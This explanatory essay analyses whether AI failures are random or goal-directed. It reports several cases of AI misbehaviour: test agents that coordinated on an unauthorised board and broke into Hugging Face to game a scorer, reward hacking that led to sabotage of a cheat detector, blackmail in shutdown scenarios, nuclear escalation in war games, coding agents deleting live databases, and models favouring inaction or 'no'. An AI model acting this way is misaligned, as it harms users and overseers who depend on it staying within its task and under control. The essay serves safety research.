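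A separate NHTSA investigation concerns glare, dust and other conditions that impair FSD's cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either failed to detect that its cameras were impaired or gave no warning until immediately before the impact. Tesla concluded that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to the stage that usually precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026).

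One of these nine incidents was fatal and none of the 58 traffic violations was, but that doesn't show that poor visibility makes FSD's errors deadlier. All nine were crashes, whereas most of the 58 were not, and one death is too few to support a comparison. Neither investigation reports how many miles FSD drove in the relevant conditions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* points out, and Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily.

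Human supervision hides errors as well. If a driver brakes in time when FSD starts to run a red light, there is no crash to count. A driver who reacts slowly may also let a recoverable error cause an injury. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its data labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA thought the count might be missing some relevant crashes as a result.

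## Are errors in unfamiliar situations random or goal-directed?

We can explain why a self-driving car ran a red light without supposing it had a motive. Language model agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, can make errors that serve an aim. Random errors seldom complete a long harmful plan, as the earlier example of a 20-step plan showed, but an agent that follows a coherent plan is far more likely to finish it. If every copy of a model has the same wrong aim, their errors also add up, whereas random errors by different copies mostly do unrelated damage.

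### Bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias and variance. Bias is the part that is in the same direction every time, and variance is the scatter from one attempt to the next. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has bias, while one that reads sometimes high and sometimes low has variance. Averaging many readings corrects for variance but not for bias.

Two hypothetical office assistants each fail 10 runs in 100. The first makes ten different mistakes, such as misfiling a letter or getting a date wrong, while the second deletes the same shared folder all ten times. If 10,000 copies of each assistant ran once, the second would delete the folder about 1,000 times, while the first would make each of its ten mistakes about 100 times.

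A consistent error isn't necessarily goal-directed. The second assistant may just have learned a bad rule about folder names. A tester could check for an aim by blocking the deletion and seeing whether the assistant looks for another way to get the same result. An agent with an aim may act very differently from run to run, because it uses whatever method is available.

### Measuring incoherence

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this division to study how capable models fail. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic or took part in its fellowship programme. They measured "error-incoherence", the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction.

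They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models, usually running each at least 30 times per question. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They recorded which automatic tests the repaired software passed in each run, so runs that failed the same tests counted as consistent.

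Errors were more incoherent on questions where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so difficulty might explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared the longer and shorter runs on each question. The longer runs were again more incoherent, although they were about as accurate. This comparison removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a run might become long because the model's reasoning is already incoherent.

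Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors. Their remaining errors were less incoherent on easy questions and, in a noisy trend, more incoherent on the hardest ones. Incoherence here is the share of error due to variance, so it can rise even when variance falls. In an invented example, a small model has 0.2 units of error from bias and 0.2 from variance, while a larger one has 0.05 from bias and 0.15 from variance. The larger model has less variance, but variance makes up 75 per cent of its error, compared with 50 per cent for the small model.

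All these models had received further training after learning to predict text, so these results don't show whether imitation or later training caused the scatter. Another experiment used transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained only to copy the steps of a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function. Each imitator then continued from its own output. Its errors became more incoherent with each step, and making the imitator larger reduced bias much faster than variance.

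The imitators learned the program's goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. This is mild evidence against Krueger's worry that an imperfect copy of a human planner would have dangerous aims. But the program had only one goal, and every recording displayed it, so the imitators had little chance to learn a different goal that fitted the recordings equally well.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They also found that averaging answers from several runs reduced variance in proportion to the number of runs. But they point out that averaging is impractical for actions in the world, which often can't be undone. An inconsistent error in a single run can therefore still cause a catastrophe.

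### Whether the measure says anything about goals

The paper drew criticism on AI safety forums, mostly over what its measure means. In the post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. At least 99.9 per cent of its error is variance, but the model could still coherently pursue goals contrary to people's interests. By the same measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent. A commenter on the post argued that the measure has little or no connection to whether a system reasons incoherently.

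The two office assistants show how serious this objection is. Give each possible outcome its own coordinate, which is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't. A failed run then differs from a correct one in two coordinates, so its squared error is 2. If a model does one particular wrong thing with probability p and is otherwise right, its average squared error is 2p. Its average outcome is off by p in each of the two coordinates, so the bias part is 2p², and

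incoherence = (2p − 2p²)/2p = 1 − p.

The assistant that deletes the folder in 10 per cent of runs therefore scores 90 per cent, only slightly below the 94.5 per cent for the assistant that fails in ten different ways. A model that took the same catastrophic action once in a million runs would score 99.9999 per cent. These scores use the squared-error version of the measure, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried, with similar results. Any such measure is badly suited to finding a rare, consistent harm, because it counts the harm as scatter when the model does the right thing most of the time.

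The test questions are also poorly suited to detecting goals, since a wrong answer about chemistry seldom advances anyone's plan. The questions about AI risk are more relevant, and Sonnet 4 answered one about disconnection differently nearly every time, which is some evidence that it had no settled aim on the matter. But RobertM objects that the paper basically assumes away deceptive schemers. A schemer that answered every test question correctly would add nothing to either bias or variance.

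Other critics questioned the explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic “Hot Mess” paper* argues that the experiments don't establish the conclusion, and focuses on how they sort questions by length of reasoning. The comparison of runs on the same question partly answers this objection. *The “Hot Mess” paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the main finding but argues that the measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

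Some of the disagreement comes from the wording. In a blog post about their work, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) wrote that failures on harder tasks are increasingly dominated by incoherence "rather than systematic misalignment". But in the paper, they add that their tasks had clear right answers, and they worry that bias would come to dominate as a model improved if developers trained it on a poorly chosen objective.

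### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In older experiments with simple agents, the errors were nearly all bias. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had kept its abilities but pursued the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made this error less common.

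Rohin Shah and colleagues gave more examples in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022). One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner too, despite the penalties. The researchers also showed Gopher, a language model trained to predict text, a few dialogues in which a system asked for the values of unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When given an expression with no unknowns, Gopher often asked a needless question first.

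Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, whereas Gopher was an imitator. The error can arise either way because its cause is the data. If the coin is always at the end of the level, "get the coin" and "run to the end" lead to the same actions, so recordings of human players would also fit both goals. These results are good evidence that errors in unfamiliar situations can be systematic. They provide little evidence about catastrophes, since the wrong goals were simple and the agents had no way to do lasting harm.

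### Emergent misalignment

Training on one kind of bad example can also change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it ordinary questions that were not about code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, for example claiming that AI should enslave people or giving advice that could injure the user. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers.

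The effect depended on the apparent intent of the examples. When the user in them asked for insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code produced no comparable effect. Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved mainly when a trigger phrase appeared, so a tester who didn't know the phrase could easily have judged it safe.

This training was imitation, since the model learned to reproduce recorded answers. But its answers to unrelated questions weren't copied from the new examples. It probably inferred what sort of author would secretly write insecure code, then answered other questions as that author might. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that controlled the misalignment and was strongest on quotations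 from morally dubious characters. Further training on a few hundred good examples largely removed the misalignment. They also produced misalignment by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers, so reinforcement learning can cause it too.

The effect also occurs in much smaller models and with training data other than code. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained such models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice and got misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. They later found that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that it can fit the examples with a smaller change by becoming bad in general. The examples contain no good advice on other subjects, so nothing in the training data corrects the broader change.

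In the 2026 *Nature* version of their work, Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a base model, which had learned only to predict text, and it became misaligned as well. The effect therefore does not require earlier training as an assistant. The model has already learned the dubious characters in human writing, and a narrow set of demonstrations can be enough to make it act like them.

These errors fall between random slips and the pursuit of a goal. The bad answers share a hostile tone, but they vary, and the model usually answers normally. An agent that wanted power would gain nothing by telling strangers that AI should rule them. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the model has a bad character than that it is following a plan.

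Reinforcement learning has produced more goal-directed misbehaviour. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheats worked. As it learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave elsewhere. When asked to work on a tool to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the tool about 12 per cent of the time. The broader misbehaviour mostly disappeared when the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, even though the model still cheated.

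### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test, ExploitGym, measured how well models could exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access.

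OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

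The share of agents that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands, and if that means at least 20,000, at most 3.5 per cent joined. But of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined. Their decisions weren't independent, because each agent used one of two models and the agents read each other's messages.

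Participation was also concentrated on particular tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in the test had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Wijk and colleagues explain that many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, so agents searched widely for ways to cheat.

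The agents seem to have wanted a passing score. They had worked out the answers to their tasks, but believed that an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. In a sample of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or records.

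OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions, which it calls a primary driver, although it also describes the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. This is closer to the first public account, in which Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". The two explanations are compatible, since an agent could want old records both for their answers and for clues about scoring.

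This behaviour was goal-directed by the test suggested earlier. When one way to fool the scorer failed, the agents tried others, and a few coordinators divided the work among hundreds of agents. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the rest. The agents' actions varied greatly but most served the same goal, so a measure of how much individual steps differed between runs could have classed much of this behaviour as random.

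The incident was also disorganized. The scorer the agents feared didn't exist in OpenAI's version of the test, so they could have submitted the answers they had. They interfered with each other's work and drew confident conclusions from a few coincidences. Many had only a vague hope of finding something useful by breaking into Hugging Face. Hundreds of agents pursued a shared aim because of a false belief, and they caused serious harm despite their confusion.

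Many agents noted that the attack was outside their task, so they had not simply misunderstood what they were allowed to do. Some also asked whether it was ethical. These doubts seldom changed what the agents did, though one refused to take part and another continued the attack but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none that tried to.

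### Where the behaviour came from

Reinforcement learning is the more likely source of the agents' persistence. OpenAI found that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. According to its technical report, the first message board began in May, when an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking other agents for it. The agents that rebuilt the board in July had trained while the earlier one was in use. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began when agents generalised from training in which they were supposed to work together.

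The model probably learned some of this behavior by imitation, since human writing is full of people who cheat, share tips and do what their colleagues do. But a model trained only to predict that writing gets no reward for passing a test, so it should be less likely to spend days trying to fool a scorer. The incident is therefore weak evidence against Cohen and Hutter's claim that pure imitators are safe, and it supports their warning about agents trained to achieve long-term results.

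The causal account comes mostly from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to examine whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms on the investigators. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

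The findings about motives also call for some caution. The records were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read and classify most of them, and they had no time to check its classification of motives in detail. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. They saw no sign that it had lied but couldn't rule this out, and some of the attacking agents ran on the same model.

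A direct test would be to run both the research model and the base model it came from many times on the same impossible tasks, with and without a message board. The investigators couldn't run the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it.

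## Do imitators copy human caution when they recognise high stakes?

Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face noted that the attack was outside their task, and nearly all of them carried on. People often act on such doubts. An administrator about to wipe a server reads the command twice, makes a backup or asks a colleague, and a model trained to copy administrators should learn to do the same. Its errors would then be rarer where they would do the most harm, so the covariance between error and harm would be negative.

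### How copied caution could reduce harm

A check can catch an imitator's own residual errors as well as the mistakes it copies from people. The hypothetical imitator from earlier, with its evenly spread errors, caused about 101,000 units of expected harm, nearly all of it in 100 high-stakes decisions. If a check catches nine errors in ten, checking every high-stakes decision reduces the expected harm to about 11,000 units, while checking only half of them reduces it to about 56,000.

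An imitator can copy human caution only if it recognises the danger. A person who knows that a folder holds the only copy of some records will be careful with it, but a model that has mistaken the contents for duplicates has no reason to be. The same mistake leads the model to delete the folder and to see no need for a check. So an imitator could check 99 per cent of its high-stakes decisions and still make most of its errors in the other 1 per cent.

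An imitator can also copy caution only if the recorded behaviour shows it. A finished report doesn't show how often its author checked the figures. Online instructions for deleting files may include a warning to make a backup first, but the page doesn't record whether the reader makes one. A model trained on such text may therefore learn to write the warning more reliably than to make the backup. A recording of an administrator's keystrokes would include the backup, but it would show the pause to reread the command only if it also kept the timing.

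Finally, the caution has to carry over to new cases and increase with the stakes. A model that has learned to back up databases may not take the equivalent precaution at a chemical plant. A model that adds a warning to every answer is no more careful with dangerous requests than with trivial ones.

### Inferring danger from carefulness

In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (2023), first presented at a workshop in 2022, Jack Hanslope and Laurence Aitchison tried to make a learner use human caution directly. They worked on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards and penalties that would explain a person's actions. A robot can then use these to plan its own actions.

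Many different rewards can explain the same actions. A person who walks around both a puddle and a cliff edge takes the same path whether the cliff is slightly worse than the puddle or a million times worse. A robot that inferred a small penalty for the cliff might later risk a short cut along the edge. But people become much more careful when a catastrophe is possible, and Hanslope and Aitchison also gave the learner signals of this carefulness.

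In an invented example, a walker slips once in 100 steps at normal speed and once in 1,000 when being careful, and care takes 1 extra unit of effort per step. Care reduces the chance of a slip by 0.009, so it is worth the effort only if the penalty for a slip is more than about 111 units. If the walker slows down beside a cliff but not beside a puddle, a learner given these figures can infer that the penalty for slipping is above 111 at the cliff and below 111 at the puddle.

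Hanslope and Aitchison tested their method on a gridworld, a simulated board of squares, that contained a cliff. With the carefulness signals, the learner could distinguish catastrophic outcomes from merely undesirable ones, which ordinary inverse reinforcement learning did poorly. The human data were ten runs by one of the authors. This shows that the idea can work, but the method builds carefulness into its model of the expert, while a language model has to learn on its own that a backup is a sign of danger.

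The method could also underestimate dangers that people have stopped noticing. If the walker passes the cliff every day at normal speed, the learner will estimate the loss from falling off at less than 111 units. The same problem arises with a driver who could swerve onto the pavement at any moment but never visibly takes care not to.

### Experts and language models in a war game

Direct comparisons of people and language models in grave decisions seldom vary the stakes, so they only partly test the hopeful argument. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared national security experts with models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The 214 experts formed 48 teams that advised the US president. They first set the rules for using a new AI system that defends ships, then planned a response after the system had killed Chinese fishermen.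 The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played 80 games, simulating a team of six in each. The models were explicitly prompted to imitate human behaviour as accurately as possible. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 did so for 10 actions and GPT-4o for 9.

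The models looked more cautious than the experts in some ways but not in others. All three were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI system choose targets, with a person deciding whether to fire. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 choose to fire on Chinese vessels in about 17 more games per 100, even though one of the priorities was to avoid escalation.

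The results on aggressiveness are mixed, although later work has described the models in this study as significantly more aggressive than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues scored aggressiveness by subtracting the number of de-escalatory actions from the number of aggressive ones. Simulating a discussion before the decision made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts. Only GPT-4o tended to become more aggressive than the experts as the discussions got longer. The score also counts all but two of the options in the second move as aggressive, including gathering foreign intelligence, although cautious people also seek information before acting. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that the classification is subjective and use it only for comparisons.

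The discussions are better evidence about copied caution. Talking a decision over is a precaution because someone may object. The simulated players rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every player as a strict pacifist, or every player as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the decisions. The models had copied the form of a careful discussion without the disagreement that makes it useful. Lamparth and colleagues expected more capable models to do better, and the discussions had already improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

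The researchers varied one hazard in the game, the accuracy of the AI system. They told some teams that it judged threats correctly 70 to 85 per cent of the time, and others 95 to 99 per cent. This had no significant effect on the recommendations of the experts or of any model, so the experts showed no clear extra caution for an imitator to copy.

### Restraint in words and in nuclear crises

More recent models showed little restraint in a harsher game. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

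Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. But the models still showed some restraint, as only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once in the 21 two-player games. GPT-5.2 reached that level twice, both times because the simulation replaced its chosen action with a more severe one to represent an accident.

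The models could escalate even while describing the danger. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", then threatened strategic nuclear strikes in the same turn. GPT-5.2 described a plan for multiple nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". All three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a distinct threshold, so a failure to recognise what nuclear weapons were doesn't seem to explain their escalation.

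Claude's announcements were also much less reliable once its actions went beyond the lowest levels. Only 3 per cent of its low-level actions were more aggressive than announced, compared with 70 per cent of its mid-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Part of this difference comes from sorting turns by the severity of the action, since more of the possible announcements are milder than a severe action. Payne interprets the rest as a deliberate strategy of building trust at low stakes and exploiting it later.

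GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without deadlines and in all of its games with them. A tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought it cautious. However, the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne couldn't fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenarios' other features.

These games are weak evidence about how much the models differ from people, because no human players took part. National leaders have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, but their decisions risked real deaths, unlike those of a person playing a game. The briefings also described one leader as tolerant of risk, and some scenarios included a warning that backing down could lead allies to defect. A faithful imitation of a reckless leader would escalate. The tendency to escalate may also not be specific to imitators. Lamparth and colleagues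 cite a history of early American war games in which replacing human players with computer models led to more nuclear use. Payne's games are stronger evidence that a model's written awareness of danger poorly predicts whether it will hold back.

### A bias towards doing nothing

In moral dilemmas, models have erred in the other direction. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave 22 problems to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and to a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the common good. The researchers asked the models either to predict what a person would decide or to advise that person.

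*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models were more likely than people to favour doing nothing in the moral dilemmas, even when acting would have helped more people. They also tended to answer "no" however the researchers worded the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. The models tended to say "no" both when asked whether to leave the call and when asked whether to stay on it. The bias towards "no" was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the models.

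A model can be biased towards the word "no" without being cautious. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar bias in older models, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A and B answers with "yes" and "no" increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31 to 203 per cent. Oh and Demberg (2025) raise a broader objection to tests of this kind in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*. They found that models' moral judgements could change when the options were labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", and concluded that earlier findings about those judgements could not be upheld.

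Cheung and colleagues partly addressed this problem in a second experiment with 474 people. They reworded the dilemmas into logically equivalent versions, and the models still preferred inaction and still preferred to answer "no". In a third experiment, with 491 people, they found the same two biases in everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum. The preference for inaction therefore seems to be more than a side effect of wording, although its size could depend on how the researchers presented the options.

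Even a real preference for inaction reduces harm only when the danger comes from acting. It would help an office assistant about to delete a hospital's records, but it could be disastrous in a system that decides whether to raise a fire alarm. Cheung and colleagues also didn't test whether the preference grew with the stakes. If it is equally strong at all stakes, it replaces harmful actions with harmful omissions without making the model more careful when the stakes are high.

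The setting may explain why models seem timid in moral dilemmas and bold in nuclear crises. Someone seeking moral advice can usually leave things as they are, whereas a player who does nothing in Payne's games may lose territory to an opponent. The models' training text may matter too, because people often urge restraint when advising strangers, while writers on nuclear strategy dwell on showing resolve. The two studies used different models, and neither tested these explanations.

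### Caution copied from people and caution added by training

All the models in these comparisons had received further training after learning to predict text, so their caution may not have come from imitation. Cheung and colleagues examined this by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1: one trained only to predict text, one also trained as a chatbot, and one, Centaur, also trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong biases towards inaction and towards "no".

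Centaur is the closest of the three to an imitator of human decisions, so the chatbot's preference for inaction probably came from its training as a chatbot. But the comparison involves only one family of models. A model that answered at random would also show no bias, and models that have only learned to predict text often answer direct questions badly.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) also suggests that later training adds restraint. In its war game, language models ran eight simulated nations. A base version of GPT-4, which had not received the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm, was less predictable than the other models and chose more severe actions, including nuclear attacks. Some of this may have been confusion rather than boldness, but both experiments suggest that a finished assistant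 is more cautious than a pure imitator would be.

The caution that training adds may also be mostly verbal. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, the raters see warnings and refusals but not whether the model would take a precaution such as making a backup, because the chatbot only writes answers. Refusing a dangerous request prevents harm, but a model can also cause harm by carrying out a harmless request wrongly. Agents have destroyed data despite explicit warnings, so developers who want agents to act cautiously probably have to train and test for that directly.

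### When models believe the stakes are real

Experiments on deliberate misconduct have mostly found that models hold back more when they think they are in a simulation, though they might be expected to hold back less because nothing is at stake. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch, Benjamin Wright and colleagues gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

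The researchers also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of those in which it said it was being tested. If real stakes had made the model more careful, it should have blackmailed less often when it said the situation was real.

But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random. A model that notices a scenario is contrived may also notice what the right answer is, so the belief itself may not have caused the difference. A model may also write that a situation is real because it is playing its part in a dramatic story. The scenario left the model few good alternatives to blackmail, and Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real use. Many models acknowledged that their actions were unethical and took them anyway, much as Claude described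 the risks of escalation in Payne's games.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides stronger evidence of a causal effect. The researchers altered models' written reasoning to show more or less awareness of being tested. Greater awareness reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, while less awareness increased them. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes a similar experiment, in which researchers suppressed internal patterns of activity associated with recognising a test. Misbehaviour increased in some cases.

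Models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to judge whether transcripts came from one or the other. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for human judges. So a low rate of misconduct in testing may partly reflect good behaviour that would not carry over to real use.

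These experiments concern deliberate misconduct, and accidents could follow a different pattern. A model that mistakes a real database for a dummy might skip the backup because it thinks nothing can be lost. Believing the stakes were real would then make it safer. None of these experiments measured whether models check more before an irreversible step when they believe its effects are real.

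## Where do language model agents' destructive actions fall?

Language model agents have wiped databases, overwritten files and taken websites offline. People usually publish accounts of such accidents because the damage was serious, so the accounts can't show whether agents err more often when a mistake would be irreversible.

### Errors and opportunities

Suppose agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 1 per cent are irreversible, and make 1,000 harmful errors, of which 5 per cent are irreversible. The error rate is 0.5 per cent for irreversible actions (50 in 10,000) and 0.096 per cent for other actions (950 in 990,000), so it is about 5.2 times as high for irreversible actions. But if 10 per cent of all actions had been irreversible, the same 50 errors would give a rate less than half that for other actions. We therefore can't tell from the 5 per cent alone whether errors concentrate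 on irreversible actions. We also need to know the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for each kind of error.

Publicity also makes irreversible errors look more common than they are. If errors were spread evenly across actions, ten of the 1,000 would be irreversible. Suppose the victims publicised all ten, but only one in 100 of the other 990. About half of the published errors would then be irreversible, even though agents were no more likely to err in irreversible actions than in others.

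The error rate also depends on what counts as an opportunity. Many destructive errors happen when nobody wanted anything deleted, so the errors should be divided by the number of times the agent could have deleted something, not the number of deletions. If the agents in the example had permission to destroy data at half of their steps, they made 50 errors in 500,000 opportunities, or one in 10,000.

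### Four accidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts at the time, after database queries came back empty, the agent ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent told him the data couldn't be recovered, but he restored them. Replit hadn't separated the live database from the development one. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and announced that the company would separate the two databases automatically.

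The same month, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI to move some coding experiments into a new folder. He described the result in *I Watched Gemini CLI Hallucinate and Delete My Files* (2025). The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. Because the folder didn't exist, the computer renamed each file to the folder's intended name instead of moving it, so each file overwrote the last. Listing the new folder before moving anything would have exposed the mistake.

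Alexey Grigorev, who runs free courses on working with data, lost his course website's database in early 2026. *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* is his account of what happened. He was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud services, and that relies on a file listing the ones that already exist. He had changed computers and left the file behind, so Terraform began to create duplicates. He asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to remove them. After he supplied the old file, the agent had Terraform destroy everything listed in it, including the live site and two and a half years of students' work. The automatic backups disappeared too. Amazon, which hosted the site, restored the database about a day later. Grigorev had not turned on deletion protection or reviewed the plan before it ran.

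Jer Crane, founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, reported a similar loss in April 2026. An agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a test environment when its credentials didn't match. It decided to delete a storage volume, apparently assuming this would affect only the test environment. The volume held the live database and its backups. The agent had found an access token created for another purpose that also allowed deletions. The hosting company, Railway, required no confirmation. Railway later recovered the data.

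Three of the four jobs looked routine: moving files, removing duplicates and fixing a credential. In the Replit case, the freeze was a clear warning, but the agent seems to have treated the database as already empty. In every case, the agent was wrong about what its command would affect. Checking the target again would have helped more than a general warning to be careful.

Any account of what the agents believed is partly guesswork. Lemkin and Crane asked their agents to explain themselves, and both agents wrote apologetic confessions. But a model writes such a confession afterwards, from the record of what it did, so the confession may not describe what caused the action, and the commands and their results are better evidence.

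Lemkin, Grigorev and Crane all got their data back. Since later correction undid most of the harm, the agents' actions weren't catastrophic by a strict definition. Recovery depended on copies that the agents didn't know about or had wrongly ruled out. An agent could have made the same error if the host had kept no copy, so the severity of an accident depends heavily on how people have set up their systems, as well as on the agent's behaviour.

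### How often agents take irreversible actions

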